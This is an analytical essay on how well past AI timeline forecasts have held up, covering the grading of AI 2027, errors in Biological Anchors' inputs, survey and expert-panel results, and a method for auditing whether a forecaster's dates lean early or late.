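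The authors also graded their own predictions. They published a spreadsheet of their rulings, which lets other people redo the sums, but the rulings on qualitative predictions depend heavily on judgement. For example, they ruled that most of these predictions were on pace, although they had imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals and found a lead of at most two months. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) provides an outside check on 53 of the scenario's predictions, and its creator invites readers to point out rulings that seem too generous or too harsh.

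### An outside objection

In the spring of 2026 a blogger argued that the overall figure of 65% made the forecast look better than it was. Uplift had scored 17%, and the blogger considered it the most important part of the forecast because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. In the blogger's view, the overall figure mostly reflected things such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice.

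Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments and explained the starting value. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so its score was an educated guess. Kokotajlo pointed out that revenue is closely tied to practical usefulness, had kept rising, and was now above the scenario's path. The blogger corrected the post in two places.

The reply answers the misreading of 17%, but the objection to the average still has some merit. If the main claim is that AI will soon accelerate AI research, ten accurate predictions about data centres can't make up for one bad prediction about acceleration. Revenue and valuation are also imperfect substitutes. The company's valuation scored 44% in February and was roughly on schedule a few months later. Private companies are revalued when they raise money, so the grade depends partly on whether the grader looks before or after a funding round.

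*AI 2027* describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027, after which AI takes over most office work within months. Another reader objected that grading the predictions for the ordinary period can't show whether the sudden change will follow.

### Slower than the scenario but faster than the forecast

A pace below 100% doesn't show that the authors' median forecasts were too early. The scenario was faster than those medians, as one of them noted in a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*.

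To test a median, an analyst can calculate the pace at which the event would arrive exactly on the median date:

break-even pace = (scenario date − start) / (median date − start)

Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. The scenario reaches that milestone in March 2027, 23 months after publication, while the middle of 2030 is 63 months after publication. Events would therefore match his forecast if they moved at about 37% of the scenario's pace. They were moving at 65%, well ahead of his forecast, which suggests that his date was too late.

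Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. If the scenario reaches AGI in October 2027 and his median means mid-2028, progress at 77% of the scenario's pace would make his date exactly right. February's figure of 65% would make it too early, July's 75% would make it about right, and the top of August's range would make it too late. The grading therefore can't show whether Kokotajlo leaned early, late or neither way.

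By November, the measure with the worst result in February had the best. Lifland and colleagues used the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to calculate that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The comparison with February isn't exact, because METR estimated the speed of AI progress as a whole, not just of software research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the estimate. Still, anyone who took 17% as the true pace in February would have been badly wrong by November.

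### The inputs of *Biological Anchors*

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published *Biological Anchors*, an influential AI forecast. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI by comparing it with biological "anchors", such as the computation in a human brain and the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra then estimated when AI companies would be able to use that much computation, with a median of around 2050.

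Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) checks the model's inputs against five years of data. It draws on a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared figures from Epoch AI with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who wrote a later version of the model. The important quantity is "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it.

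| Yearly growth | Forecast | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The other two forecasts imply the 2.8.) Cotra and Davidson were close on companies' spending and on the price of computation. Their forecast for computation was somewhat low because they left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error, on algorithms, accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

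Alexander describes the gap to be crossed as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. A simple division shows how much each input matters:

- With both forecasts as they were, closing the gap takes about 22 years.
- Correcting only the computation reduces this to 18 years.
- Correcting only the algorithms reduces it to 13 years.
- Correcting both reduces it to just under 12 years.

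The real models are more complicated, but the result is similar. Davidson's model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. When Crox put Epoch's figures into it, the median moved to 2030.

The anchors added little error to the forecast, though they drew most of the ridicule when the report came out. Alexander thinks that several were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Some were too high and others too low, so their weighted average was close to the most plausible one, and using that one alone barely changes the date. Even if the errors had not offset each other, needing ten times as much computation would have added less than two years at the growth Cotra expected.

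Cotra based her estimate for algorithms mainly on a paper about image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved about every 16 months, a gain of roughly 68% a year. Cotra suspected that progress toward human-level AI would be slower than progress on such a narrow task, so she lowered the rate to about 30% a year. The true rate was about 200%. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where most of the gains have already been made. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the error came from Cotra's reduction and the rest from the choice of task.

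People could have caught this early. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the estimate rested on one paper. Two years after the report, the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had estimated. Hobbhahn also objected that Cotra had entered several key inputs as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

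Alexander calls the forecast's conclusion about twenty years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so he is inferring that error from what people now expect, whereas the errors in the inputs have been measured. The 2050s could still turn out to be right despite those errors if progress stalled for two decades, but that seems unlikely at present. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

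### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model

*Biological Anchors* was easy to correct because other people could measure its most important inputs. In 2025 the blogger titotal argued that the timelines model behind *AI 2027* lacked this advantage, having found very little empirical validation for it. The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat stronger.

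The main dispute was over how time horizons grow. Lifland had given a 45% chance that their growth was "superexponential", meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last, even before AI starts to help with research. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting length. If each doubling takes 5% less time, the limit is 90 months.

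Early data can hardly distinguish these curves from steady growth:

| Doublings | Steady growth | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 months | 12.2 months |
| 12 | 54 months | 32 months |

After three doublings the curves are about five weeks apart, a gap that noise in a few measurements can easily hide. By the twelfth doubling they are almost two years apart. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on an assumption that nobody could check when the team made it.

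titotal also objected to how the team had used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The team had fitted a curve to the scores but then replaced its prediction with a judgement about when AI would reach the top score. That judgement did not fit well with the model's own path for time horizons.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted that the published graph misrepresented the model, dropped one of the arguments for superexponential growth, agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and awarded titotal $500. But he defended the idea behind the curve, arguing that an AI that can manage a hundred-year project probably needs few new skills for a thousand-year one, while going from one-day projects to ten-day ones may require many. He also thought that estimating an important factor by judgement was better than leaving it out, and that the model was still the "least bad"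 one available. He said the model's other assumptions gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, even with no superexponential growth.

Modelers who leave out everything nobody has measured are also guessing, because they treat those things as having no effect. But readers may give a date from a simulation more weight than the same date from someone's intuition, and much of this simulation was based on intuition. Lifland conceded that the *AI 2027* team hadn't made this prominent enough. The forecasting group FutureSearch used the same model with its own inputs and got a median of 2032, while the team's inputs gave 2027 or 2028.

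The critique shows that the date was poorly supported, but not that it was too early, because a badly justified assumption can be wrong in either direction. Lifland had already allowed for unknown mistakes in the model by setting his own median at 2030, later than the model's output of December 2028. In August 2026 he said he was glad he had made the adjustment because 2030 looked more right. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027. If they are right, both dates were too late and the adjustment made his forecast worse.

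### When errors in the parts reach the final date

An error in a growth rate usually does more damage than an error in a level, because it accumulates for as long as the forecast runs. If effective compute has to grow by a fixed factor, the wait is

T = log(factor) / log(yearly growth)

Doubling the assumed rate of progress halves the forecast wait, however long it was. An error in the starting point or endpoint only adds or subtracts a fixed period. An analyst with limited time should therefore check the rates first, especially those with little evidence behind them.

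A reviewer should check the direction of each component's error as well as its size. In Cotra's report, the errors in the anchors went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, but the errors in the growth rates all made the forecast date for AGI later, so they added up. Averaging the sizes of the errors would hide this difference. The reviewer should instead put the corrected inputs into the model, first one at a time and then all together, and see how the date moves.

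In November, Lifland and colleagues tried another approach, keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup in progress from AI. The median date in these runs for AI that surpasses human researchers was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, because the acceleration built up more slowly in those runs than in most that matched METR's estimate. This method uses the model's assumptions about how its parts are related, but very few runs had produced so large an acceleration by November. Such an unlikely result is a reason to doubt the model, including its later predictions. The team therefore looked for faults in the model and compared the result with simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

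Checking a forecast's components can't reveal a missing one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that *Biological Anchors* considered only one route to AGI. In his view, if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner, so the model would tend to predict AGI too late even if every input were right. Existing methods have since improved faster than Cotra expected, and no replacement has been needed so far. A model that leaves out obstacles, such as a shortage of training data, will tend to predict AGI too early.

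Finally, the component has to be relevant to the step people disagree about. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the November forecasts fall short here. He had largely endorsed METR's findings, but they concern how far AI has automated AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI research may be automated soon. They doubt that automated researchers could quickly produce AI that matches top experts at everything, because that may require data from outside AI research that takes a long time to collect.

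Suppose two people both raise their chance of automated AI research by the end of 2027 from 20% to 80%. One thinks that if this happens, there is an 80% chance that AI matching top experts will follow before 2028, so her probability of getting both rises from 16% to 64%. The other puts that chance at 10%, so his rises only from 2% to 8%. METR's evidence can't show which of them is right about how likely expert-level AI is to follow.

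## What scored AI forecasts show

Since 2022, three large projects have collected dated AI forecasts and compared some of them with what happened. The projects cover the years when chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents arrived, mostly after the Metaculus tournament's questions had closed.

### Forecasts from just before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and four of those asked what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to the actual results:

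| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results came sooner than either group expected. However, a test for a lean toward early or late error should leave out the Olympiad question, which asked for the year AI would win gold and so could resolve by 2025 only if AI had won. On the other three questions, superforecasters gave the outcomes an average probability of 12%, and experts gave them 30%. If the three results were independent, calibrated forecasters would do as badly as the superforecasters, in either direction, only about 2% of the time, and as badly as the experts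 about 24% of the time. But all three benchmarks test language models, so the results may amount to one surprise, and a single outcome with a 12% chance is unremarkable.

The participants were not gloomy about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected far more carbon dioxide capture:

| Climate technology in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
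|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air (million tonnes a year) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

On both AI and climate, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made the specialists more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

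Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, predicting no change would have been even less accurate than the superforecasters' forecasts.

### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers at the end of 2024 to forecast the following year. The 421 people who replied were nothing like a cross-section of the public, or even of AI researchers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks:

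| Benchmark | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

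Four of the five results were above the median forecast, but two of them only slightly. Five coin tosses would split at least this unevenly 38% of the time. The RE-Bench figure is also uncertain because it comes from only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and another model might have scored higher.

Some people explained their forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, by saying that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of drawing scrutiny. A forecaster who reasons this way can be right about what AI can do and still be wrong about the recorded score.

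The largest error was in the forecast of the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the questionnaire, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was partly out of date. If respondents had applied the same growth to the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, their median forecast would have been about $22 billion. At the actual rate of growth, revenue passed $16 billion about five months before the end of the year and $22 billion about two and a half months before, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of the time by which the forecast was too late.

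Respondents overestimated how much notice the public would take of AI. They forecast that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but only about 0.6% did.

The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI's own ratings of the dangers of its models would rise. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They mostly doubted that models could give much help to people without expertise in such weapons. All three ratings rose. If the three were independent, the forecasts implied only a 12% chance of this.

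### Cotra marks her own forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Biological Anchors*, came third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced a jump from 2% to 24% about a week after she answered. She had also overestimated public concern and greatly underestimated revenue, which she forecast at about $17 billion.

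The revenue question asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve. Cotra first thought she had misread it as asking for the whole year's revenue, which did come to about $17 billion. But she decided the match with her forecast was a coincidence, because she had probably just multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate. She could easily have accepted the first explanation and counted the forecast as a success.

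She overestimated progress on benchmarks and underestimated AI's usefulness, the reverse of what she calls the conventional wisdom. One of the most accurate people in a survey can therefore be too early on benchmarks while the median respondent is about right or slightly late.

She then made these forecasts for the end of 2026:

| Quantity | Starting point | Median | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
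| Longest 50% time horizon | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Yearly revenue of the three companies | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 to $300 billion |
| People naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |

She gave a 10% chance to AI automating nearly all AI research and development by then. She also listed five things she thought AI would still be unable to do, with about 80% confidence in each prediction. One was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top venue in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

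The first of these forecasts looked too low in less than two months. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, wrote in a second post on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for software now felt "much too conservative". She guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

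The 12-hour estimate alone could not justify such a large change, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end is barely above the previous record. But Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. The model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

She also doubted that METR could make new tasks fast enough to measure horizons through the end of the year. If AI improves slowly, scorers can use the existing tasks to show that a forecast was too early, but if it improves quickly, the tasks will run out and nobody will be able to measure how late the forecast was. A collection of scored forecasts may therefore understate a bias toward late dates.

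### The expert panel on coding

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from people who are less absorbed in AI forecasting than the AI Digest's readers. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked its experts what share of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the best model would solve. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

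Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The implied date was almost five years too late.

This is a large miss, but it rests on only a few problems. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three, so the new model added only two to the total. With so few problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still too low, because it was about the best score and not the underlying rate, but the five-year error reflects the short, noisy test more than the speed of AI progress.

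The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon also look likely to be too low. By May, the measured horizon had passed the public's forecast for the end of 2026 and was within about 18 minutes of the median expert's forecast and 24 minutes of the median superforecaster's.

Neither result is a fair sample of the panel's forecasts, because a forecast that overestimates a record can't be proven wrong before its deadline. The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 will be a better test, since they all come due together.

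### A Millennium Prize problem, twelve years early

The clearest test of LEAP's panel so far is a question about mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives medians of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

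On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine reports that Charles Fefferman, the mathematician who wrote the problem's official description, was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

The experts' probabilities imply a median date of around 2038, nearly thirteen years after their forecast, but the solution came after about one year. How much this should have surprised them depends on the probability they gave to a solution in the first year. They gave a 10% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, which implies about 4.5% for the first year if the hazard was constant.

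The official rules complicate this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. That requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster, noticed these rules and gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

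The median expert's 10% for 2027 is hard to reconcile with the rules, which would have required a solution to appear by the end of 2025. Many of the experts were probably forecasting the solution itself, without the two-year wait. If they did allow for the wait, their 20% by 2030 implies at least a 20% chance of publication by the end of 2028, or roughly 6.5% in the first year. In both cases, they gave about a 5% chance to what happened.

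Scoring the forecasts by the literal rules would lead to the opposite conclusion. The 2027 question will resolve "no" because the two years won't have passed, so anyone who gave it 10% will seem to have expected AI slightly too early. An analyst testing for a lean toward early or late error should score the date of the proof and report the official resolution separately.

Some mathematicians had a different objection, that OpenAI's proof applies a smooth outside force to the fluid. The official wording allows this, but Scientific American notes that many experts think of the problem without such a force, so some might say that OpenAI solved it only through a loophole. This objection no longer affects the forecast, because in November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof without the force, which Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in "Unforced Euler singularity,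 unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...". On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems.

The reasons LEAP's experts gave for their forecasts show what misled them. Those with low forecasts often pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or said that today's kind of AI could not produce the necessary ideas. Those with high forecasts pointed to the Olympiad results and to the fact that a proof can be checked. Many also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". The first solution came about two months later than he predicted, from a rival company.

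Forecasters on the website Metaculus also gave dates that were too late. In November 2025, the 61 forecasters on a question by the user isinlor (2020) had a median of September 2031 for the next solution to any Millennium problem. They gave a 25% chance of a solution by October 2028. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median was June 2035 in late 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026, three months before OpenAI published its solution. That six-month shift over about seven months is roughly what drift alone would produce.

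### Counting the other mathematics results

Many more open problems were solved around the same time as the prize problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. A forecaster who extended the trend would have expected one or two.

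Many of the results came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly one in seventeen. Counterexamples, which are often easier to find than general proofs, made up only 21% of the results.

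The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that people who understood the new ideas in these papers could use them to do many new things. Cotra had been about 80% sure that AI wouldn't write a paper fit for a top venue in 2026, but it did so almost three months before the year ended.

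This is overwhelming evidence that forecasts for mathematics were too late, but much weaker evidence that forecasters generally predict too late. A few models produced most of the results, so anyone who failed to foresee those models would have been wrong about all 32 problems at once.

### Where progress fell short

Some forecasts were too early. The score on SWE-bench Verified fell short of its forecast, and Lifland and Kokotajlo found that events were running behind the dates in *AI 2027*. In December 2024, Elon Musk said it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this forecast, which was plainly too early, among several bold ones by company leaders.

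The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, graded ten of its own predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. These grades can't show whether its writers lean early or late, because a prediction that something will happen within a year can fail only by being too early.

There are also signs of uneven progress in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites among its evidence a jump in AI capabilities that then flattened out, and AI's continuing struggle to run a business. It also gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible. All of this is reason for caution about any forecast that assumes the mathematics results are typical.

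### Does the lean depend on the quantity?

The forecasts of AI's abilities mostly lean late. A fair count includes only questions with a fixed date that has passed, which are the three benchmarks from the 2022 tournament and the five from the survey for 2025. Seven of the eight results were above the median forecast. If the results were independent and equally likely to fall above or below the median, a split at least that uneven would happen 7% of the time. Without RE-Bench and FrontierMath, where the forecasts were almost exactly right, five of the six results were above the median, and a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. The benchmarks point the same way as those in the Metaculus tournament, but they are not strong enough evidence on their own to show that forecasts lean late.

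Revenue forecasts for 2025 were also too low. This is only one question about one year, and it isn't fully independent of the benchmark results, since better models attract more customers. Still, it is evidence against the idea that forecasters expect AI capabilities too late but revenue too early.

Forecasts of how society will respond to AI have a worse record than technical forecasts, and the errors on public concern tended to be early. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same contrast in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical forecasts mostly held up. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then act as agents, and that 2026 would be the age of the AI assistant. His political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Forecasters can extrapolate benchmark scores, but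 they have no similar trend to follow in politics.

Some timeline milestones depend on both AI's abilities and its adoption. A forecast of when AI will be able to do most office jobs is mainly about ability, while a forecast of when it will have replaced most office workers also depends on employers, laws and voters. Someone could reasonably move the first date earlier because of the benchmark errors, but those errors give little reason to change the estimated delay between the two dates.

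### Does it depend on the group or the year?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen months. He says he underestimated progress too, although critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

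The 2022 tournament supports ranking superforecasters below experts in how much AI progress they expect, but that ranking may already be out of date. In late 2025, superforecasters still tended to expect less progress than experts where the two groups disagreed. In LEAP's 2026 survey, however, the median superforecaster expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public.

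Superforecasters may have been quicker to learn from their mistakes. LEAP has twice asked its panel how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose between summer 2025 and spring 2026 by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. Because an expected level is an average, revisions to it should average zero. The increases therefore suggest that the 2025 forecasts were too low, although everyone was responding to the same nine months of news.

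*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) recounts that in 2025 the forecaster Nate Silver thought AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two years. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on the benchmark that Bastani and colleagues run. Matching skilled forecasters is easier than matching top ones, but Cowen's forecast looks much better than Silver's in this one case.

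The year a forecast was made doesn't explain much of the error. Forecast dates were too late in the 2022 tournament, about right for most benchmarks in the survey for 2025, and too late again in LEAP's forecasts from late 2025, so forecasters were not steadily learning to expect faster progress. The survey for 2025 also had other advantages over the tournament. Its forecasts were for only one year ahead, its respondents followed AI closely, and about two thirds of them answered after OpenAI had announced o3. Nobody has put the same questions to the same groups in several different years, so the effects of the year, the group and the length of the forecast can't be separated.

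### What carries over to AGI dates

The evidence so far gives little support for adopting the AGI dates of the forecasters with the best short-run records. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risks. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later.

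The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that the survey's respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence. It says that this would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. The inference is naive because respondents with later dates were equally right about the benchmarks, so the same reasoning would also put AI on track for their dates. People can agree on next year's scores but expect human-level machine intelligence decades apart because they disagree about how much those scores matter.

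Another approach is to assume that a group's AGI date is wrong by the same factor as its short-run dates. LEAP's median of 2050 for AGI was about 24 years away when the panel gave it. The answer then depends entirely on which error the analyst borrows:

| Short-run forecast | Actual wait as a share of forecast wait | Corrected AGI date |
|---|---|---|
| Typical benchmark in the survey for 2025 | About 1 | 2050 |
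| AI revenue in the survey for 2025 | About 0.6 | 2040 |
| Millennium Prize problem (LEAP) | About 0.08 | 2028 |

The last row probably overstates the correction. It is easier to train AI to find proofs, which a computer can check, than to give good legal advice or devise a good business strategy, which no computer can check. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on whichever occupation takes AI the longest to master. On the other hand, the first row comes from a different group, most of whom expected AI much sooner than LEAP's experts did. The experts' own record on coding and mathematics is a reason to think 2050 is more likely too late than too early, but it can't show by how much.

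LEAP collected that date in April and May 2026, before most of the mathematics results, so asking the panel again would be informative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that experts' dates have moved earlier only because people habitually place AGI 15 to 25 years away. If habit is the main cause, the panel's next median will still be more than twenty years off. If the experts respond to evidence, their date should move much closer after a year in which AI solved two problems they had expected to take until the late 2030s.

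## How an outsider can audit a claim of balance

A forecaster who says her dates are as likely to be too late as too early is making a claim about her whole record. Outsiders can check it, but only if they choose the milestones and the test before they know how those choices affect the answer. An auditor who starts from three famous misses and then makes those choices can reach almost any conclusion.

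The work falls into five steps:

| Step | What the forecaster should publish | What an auditor can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the forecasts | A dated list of all of them, including abandoned ones | Search posts, interviews and web archives by a fixed rule, and publish the rule |
| Recover what each one meant | The milestone, conditions and probability, and whether the date is a mode, median or mean | Score every reasonable reading and report whether the results agree |
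| Fix the rules | Who will judge, on what evidence and by when | Write and date a scoring plan before looking up any outcomes |
| Score | Each ruling, with a reason | Have two people rule separately, without seeing the forecast dates |
| Report the limits | How many forecasts are still open | Work out how large a lean the sample could have revealed |

### Collecting every forecast

The yearly State of AI Report is a good model of record keeping. Its writers end each edition with about ten predictions for the following twelve months and grade them in the next edition. They give a reason for each verdict and never edit the original wording. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. A list of only the hits or only the misses would be accurate but misleading.

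Most forecasters keep no such list, so the auditor has to search for past forecasts, and people publish and repeat striking dates more often than dull ones. For each year, the auditor can use the date the forecaster had most recently stated as of 1 January. A forecast she repeated in ten interviews then counts only once a year.

Sometimes a third party has recorded how forecasts changed. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* charts the median dates that three contributors to *AI 2027* gave, in April 2025, January 2026 and April 2026, for the arrival of a superhuman coder. All three medians moved later during 2025, and two then moved earlier. An auditor who stopped in January 2026 would have seen only the shifts to later dates.

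Some forecasts have a date but no milestone. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, quotes Amodei as expecting AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. No outcome could clearly prove him wrong, so the auditor should list this forecast as impossible to score. Inventing a precise milestone for him would be unfair, and leaving the remark out would make the record look more testable than it is.

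### A share of votes reported as a probability

People use "timelines" to mean very different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six, including AI with particular abilities, a point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone. Even a careful organisation can misstate what a correct number means, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its first report on the LEAP panel in November 2025.

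The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP's own panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. It reported the average answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves, 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and 28% for "slow" progress.

A reader objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that the words "best match" were missing. The panelists had only three scenarios to choose from, so even a world with almost no progress would count as "slow". The slow scenario was ambitious, with AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. One of the report's authors agreed to add the qualification.

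Six days later the reader raised a more serious problem, that the answers might not be probabilities. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure of it. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't give her probability of winning.

Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will still call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of a change so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects no votes for "rapid". If both give the average share they expect, both answer 23%, but the first thinks there is no chance that "rapid" will win the vote and the second thinks there is a 23% chance. An auditor therefore can't recover either expert's probability from the answer.

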